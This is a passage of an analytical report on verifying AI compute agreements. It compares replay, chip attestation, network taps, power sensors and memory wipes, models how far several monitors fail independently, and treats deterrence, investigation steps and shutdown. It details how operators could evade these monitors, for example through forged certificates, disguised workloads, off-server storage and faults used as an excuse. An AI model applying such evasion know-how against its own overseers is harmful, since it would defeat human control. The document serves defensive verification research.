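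Re-execution doesn't require the verifier to trust the chip that produced the reply. If the summary came from another model, controlling that chip won't help the operator reproduce it with the approved weights. The verifier must instead trust the sealed environment and know where the record came from. An operator who computed the hash itself could have sent the customer one summary and recorded another, so the hash should come from a tap. The verifier also checks only a sample of the records. If 1% of all records are false and the verifier checks 300, the operator has a 5% chance of escaping detection.

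A certificate is better evidence than a replay of where the computation took place, because the signing key belongs to a particular chip. A replay shows that the approved model gives this summary for this lease, but not which machine produced it. Exact replay narrows down the possible machines because rounding differs between generations of chips, but in Cankaya's tests the H100 and H200 gave identical results.

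An operator could provide both kinds of evidence for the same reply. Cankaya found that an H100 produced the same numerical results with its confidential mode on or off, so a verifier could replay work that carries a certificate if the protected program also recorded the batch size.

However, both methods start from a record. Secret training on 1,000 of the chips would leave no record to check, so neither method would detect it.

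## Hidden work and the value of combining monitors

A verifier can check accuracy one reply at a time, because each certificate or replay gives evidence about a particular record. Hidden work leaves no record, so to check completeness the verifier has to subtract the computation the declared work needed from the computation the 10,000 chips could have done. An error in either figure can hide undeclared work, and the operator usually knows both figures better than the verifier does.

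Scher and Thiergart give an example from training, where chips often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. If a chip repeats the whole forward pass, and the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward one, each training step takes about four units of work instead of three. An operator with enough memory to skip this repetition could claim to be doing it and use a quarter of the chips for something else.

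Evidence that some kinds of work were impossible doesn't have this weakness. If the links between units are too slow to carry gradients, chips in different units can't take part in the same large training run, no matter how wasteful the declared work was. Each unit could still train a smaller model by itself.

### What each monitor adds

Certificates would come closest to direct proof, because a chip that could run only approved software and couldn't lose its certificates couldn't do hidden work. That requires features that don't exist yet. Network taps limit what an operator can get out of hidden work, and current sensors can detect work that sends no data over a network cable. Neither measures how much computing the declared work needed.

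Replay can help supply that figure. Cankaya points out that a replay exact enough to reproduce the rounding also confirms the batch size, the software and the way the chips divided the work. The verifier could use these details to simulate how busy the chips' circuits and memory should have been, and compare the simulation with the number of tokens the data centre produced. Cankaya calls this resource accounting. The research he mentions on this method was unpublished when he wrote.

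*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a more detailed scheme for chips with a guarantee processor. The server or the AI chip would declare in real time how each block of memory was about to change, and random recomputation could test whether the declarations were true. It is still an open question whether power use or timing could also corroborate them. If they could, an external sensor could help check an in-system record while the work was running.

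### Memory challenges and wipes

Hidden work also needs somewhere to keep its weights and data. Cankaya's timed memory challenges can confirm that the declared weights are in a machine's memory. They can also test whether there is room for anything else, if the operator first does a memory wipe, which overwrites the entire memory with known values.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a trial of this method by Amodo Design. It works as follows:

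1. The verifier sends the machine a random number.
2. The machine uses it to calculate a value, called a label, for each place in memory.
3. The verifier requests labels from random places and accepts only correct answers that arrive before a deadline.

The label for place $n$ is

$$L(n) = H(n, L(p_1), \ldots, L(p_k))$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are places whose labels the machine has already calculated. Nobody can produce a label without first producing those it depends on. The verifier could send random data instead, but sending the 500 terabytes that a whole rack needs would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link.

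The deadline has to be too short for the machine to discard a label and recalculate it on request. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the server's processor could compute 40,900 hashes. It therefore stored only labels that take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. The machine has to compute many other labels along the way, so filling 130 gibibytes of memory in one piece would take about 61 hours. Amodo greatly reduced this time by dividing the memory into smaller pieces and processing them in parallel. Its first published results were wrong because they had left out part of this security requirement.

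On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, an early version of the program overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory, plus an attached drive. The engineers then timed the method on a server with H200 GPUs and used the results to estimate that one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its drives. Drives are much slower to overwrite: one advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, so the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day.

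If these estimates held for the 10,000 chips, a weekly wipe that excluded the drives would take up 0.4% of the chips' time, equivalent to losing 43 chips. Including the drives would take up at least 14%, equivalent to losing about 1,400 chips.

A weekly wipe would make a long hidden training run difficult, because the operator would have to preserve the unfinished model through every wipe. It would not prevent hidden work between wipes. The verifier would also need to check what the operator loads after each wipe, since the operator could disguise the model as declared data.

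An operator could also cheat by storing one server's labels on another server and keeping a hidden model on the first. Fetching data from another server takes only a microsecond or two, well within the one-millisecond deadline. To prevent this, the verifier has to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

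A wipe can never cover all of a machine's memory, because the machine needs some of it to run the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce the unwiped memory to less than one gibibyte. That is too little to hold a model with 27 billion one-byte weights, but enough for an encryption key or a very small model.

### Two monitors with a shared weakness

No monitor covers everything, so most proposals combine several. Combining them helps more when they fail independently, meaning that when one misses a violation, the others are no more likely to miss it. Two external monitors can fail for the same reason even if both are independent of the operator's system.

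Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of violations. If their failures are independent, both miss $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause, such as a bribed guard, blinds both. If each monitor still misses 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases, and the chance that both miss is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2 \approx 0.053$$

or 5.3%. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness would reduce this only to 5.0%, whereas a third independent monitor would reduce the 1% to 0.1%. The verifier would gain far more by replacing the guard.

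Even 5.3% is optimistic if the operator can choose when to cheat. An operator who knows that the guard takes bribes will cheat only on that guard's shifts, and both monitors will miss nearly everything. Cankaya warns that an attacker can also practise in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably.

Monitors combine best when evading one makes the violation easier for the other to detect. Judging by the small-scale tests of Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise that best hid training from a facility's power meter would increase a hidden job from 720,000 chip-hours to between 1.4 and 2.6 million. The larger job is harder to hide from a verifier who counts chip-hours.

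Multiplying the miss rates makes sense only when both monitors test for the same violation, because otherwise an operator can choose the violation that is easier to hide. An operator might also commit a small violation of each kind, each below its own threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the size of a violation that would matter overall.

### How independent the six layers are

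Baker and colleagues claim that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers of verification, each sufficient to verify compliance by itself. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

The technical layers share several parts, including the declarations with which they all compare their evidence. These declarations may include how efficiently the operator used the hardware. If the operator understates its efficiency and the verifier uses that figure to interpret both network traffic and power readings, both methods will allow too many chip-hours for the declared work.

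Taps and sensors would also rely on the same kind of trusted computer cluster to analyse their data and repeat computations. If both layers used the same clusters, an operator who could control the clusters' results would defeat both. Similarly, if the declared work and the replay ran on the same vendor's chips, one hidden flaw might affect both the certificates and the replay meant to check them.

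Reference recordings can make a current sensor depend on the chip's own security. If the verifier relies on attestation to know what the chip ran during the recording, an operator who stole the signing key could forge certificates and also run training during the recording without the verifier knowing. Kimpson found that a corrupted reference can fail silently, so the sensor's readings might then seem to confirm the forged certificates.

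Taps and sensors also cover only the chips that the verifier knows about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the April version of the gateway design, leaves undeclared chips out of scope. The verifier's devices elsewhere would therefore not detect work done in a hidden data centre.

Whistleblowing and interviews are valuable additions because they have little in common with the devices. A technician who helps the operator bypass a tap might later report it. But both methods depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, so they share a weakness. Baker and colleagues doubt that they would be reliable against small-scale use of a model, which needs few people.

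Nobody has measured how often the six layers would fail together, so the number of layers is a poor guide to the chance of detection. A verifier could avoid some of the overlap by measuring efficiency on its own hardware, making its own reference recordings, and using separate clusters for traffic and sensor data. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

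### Deterring an operator who wants to stay hidden

Detection doesn't have to be certain to prevent cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) notes that cryptographers usually assumed either a semi-honest adversary, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, which does anything that might work. The paper adds the covert adversary, which will break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies and governments.

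Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$, which the designers can choose. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, they obtained a protocol only a constant factor slower than one that assumes everyone follows the rules.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI verification. If $d$ is the probability of detection, $C$ the cost of detection to the operator, and $G$ the expected gain from cheating, the operator has no reason to cheat when

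$$dC > G$$

The penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain when the chance of detection is 5%, but only slightly larger than the gain when the chance is 95%.

The formula treats the gain as something the operator keeps even after detection, for example because it has already copied the forbidden model out of the building. If the verifier can stop the violation before it pays off, the operator gains only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

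$$dC > (1-d)G$$

With $d = 95\%$, a penalty of just over 5% of the gain is then enough to deter cheating. Aumann and Lindell make a similar distinction. In their strongest version, a cheater whom the others detect learns nothing, and so keeps no gain from cheating. A verifier might therefore deter more cheating by detecting a training run in its first week than by raising the chance of eventual detection from 95% to 99%.

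A long violation also gives the verifier many chances to detect it. If each day carries an independent 5% chance of detection, a 60-day training run has about a 5% chance of staying hidden. This calculation doesn't hold if the operator has found a flaw in the monitoring that works every time, because the days are then not independent.

Deterrence fails if the gain is larger than any penalty. A state that expected a secret AI model to give it a decisive military advantage might go ahead even if it were sure to be caught, provided that detection came too late to stop it. This model of deterrence therefore fits a company that could lose its licence better than a government that believes its survival is at stake.

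### Faults as an excuse

The formula also assumes that the operator will be blamed for every detected violation, but a failed check doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the verifier detects 95% of violations, but the operator can pass off 80% of those as malfunctions. The effective value of $d$ is then 19%, and the operator's loss from being caught has to be more than five times the gain from the violation. Punishing every mismatch would be no better. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats software bugs as deliberate violations, and he cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

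Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each monitor independently gives a false alarm in 1% of honest cases and misses 10% of violations. Requiring both to agree lowers the false alarm rate to 0.01% but raises the miss rate to 19%. Raising an alarm when either one flags a case lowers the miss rate to 1% but raises the false alarm rate to 1.99%.

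| Rule | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either monitor detects something | 2% | 1% |
| Alarm only if both do | 0.01% | 19% |

A verifier can get some of the benefit of both rules by looking more closely after the first alarm. A large data centre might produce thousands of unusual current readings an hour, and each could trigger an automatic memory challenge or a request for records from the chip concerned. Inspectors would get involved only if the problem persisted.

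The investigation procedure that Cankaya proposes would demand more and more disclosure until it ended in a finding of either technical error or malice. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, from mildest to most severe:

1. Ask the operator to clarify.
2. Carry out a focused investigation.
3. Demand more intrusive monitoring of the part in question.
4. Demand a temporary pause of the chips.
5. Impose partial penalties.

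Some failures, such as not producing the data behind a hash, can count as violations without proof of intent. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could allow the same presumption.

This makes malfunctions a less useful excuse, but hardware sometimes loses data, so the verifier would have to tolerate some failures. If it accepted one lost record in a million, the 10,000 chips could leave about 2,600 replies a day unexplained. Those replies wouldn't help an operator hide a training run, but they would be more than enough to hide a single dangerous answer.

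Even when the verifier is sure that a violation took place, it may not know whom to blame. A cloud company might not know what its customer ran, and a government might not know what a company did. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own hardware or territory. Since they should notice a violation before a foreign verifier does, failure to report it would suggest complicity. But that failure could also reflect incompetence, and a government could report a company whose violation it had secretly ordered.

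### Which mix suits which verifier

A customer checking a provider has the easiest task. The customer needs to know that the promised model produced the replies, and perhaps that nobody else read the requests. No completeness check is needed, because the customer doesn't need to know what the provider's other chips were doing. The provider also probably has no influence over the chip's maker, so attestation is a reasonable basis for the check. NVIDIA already offers attestation for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, and says it covers the configuration of the GPUs and the switches between them. A customer who doubts the attestation could add random replay.

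Commercial services can also build the penalty into the system. *VeriLLM* (2025) is a design for networks in which strangers' computers run models and check each other's work for payment. Operators might approve everything without doing the computation, so each checker must commit to its results before learning which parts it will have to reveal, and its operator loses a deposit if the results are wrong. Checking jobs look the same as ordinary requests, so operators can't single them out as the only jobs to run correctly.

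A regulator checking a domestic developer needs a completeness check if the rules restrict training. It can usually trust the chip vendor more than a foreign state could, and it can demand documents, enter buildings and prosecute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, observes that governments willing to accept considerably less assurance could rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports, and might not need comprehensive monitoring. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. A stricter regulator could sensibly combine attestation, a power meter on each section of the building and whistleblower protection, and use replay when something looks wrong. If the developer designs its own chips, the regulator should rely less on attestation.

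Rival states can't assume that any vendor is neutral, and each has to worry that the other's monitors will steal its secrets. Cankaya recommends network taps and re-execution in clusters that check each other, supported by physical guarding, suppression of radio leaks, resource accounting and memory wipes. He wants equipment that states could install on existing chips within weeks or months, and urges researchers to give very low priority to work on processors that both sides would trust.

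Baker and colleagues would keep security features in the chips as one of the six layers because these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. The disagreement is partly about timing, since states that needed an agreement next year would have to use separate devices but could add better chips as they replaced old ones. National intelligence is useful throughout because a state may be able to gather it without the other side's cooperation, though its findings are harder to prove to a third party.

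### Powering the chips off

If the states don't trust any of these monitors, Barnett suggests that they might first require full visibility into every workload. As a last resort, they could take the much simpler step of powering off or disconnecting their AI chips and letting inspectors from rival states confirm it. A strong enough suspicion that the other side has subverted the monitoring could make this necessary, even if the monitoring hasn't failed.

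A completeness check is far easier when the operator declares no workload. Any significant current through a chip's power cable is then a violation, so the verifier doesn't need a reference recording, an estimate of efficiency or access to anyone's traffic. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power supplies and make sure nobody turned the chips back on or took them elsewhere.

In the running case, shutting down the whole data centre would idle 10,000 chips worth about $300 million and cut off service to the approved model's customers. A verifier could limit the damage by reserving shutdowns for disputes it can't resolve any other way. Shutting down one unit of 256 chips would remove only 2.6% of the data centre's capacity.

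Powering off large data centres also wouldn't control a dangerous model that already existed. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs may run on a cluster of only a few, and that states might be unable to verify that a rival had deleted every copy. States would then also have to find and monitor the small clusters.
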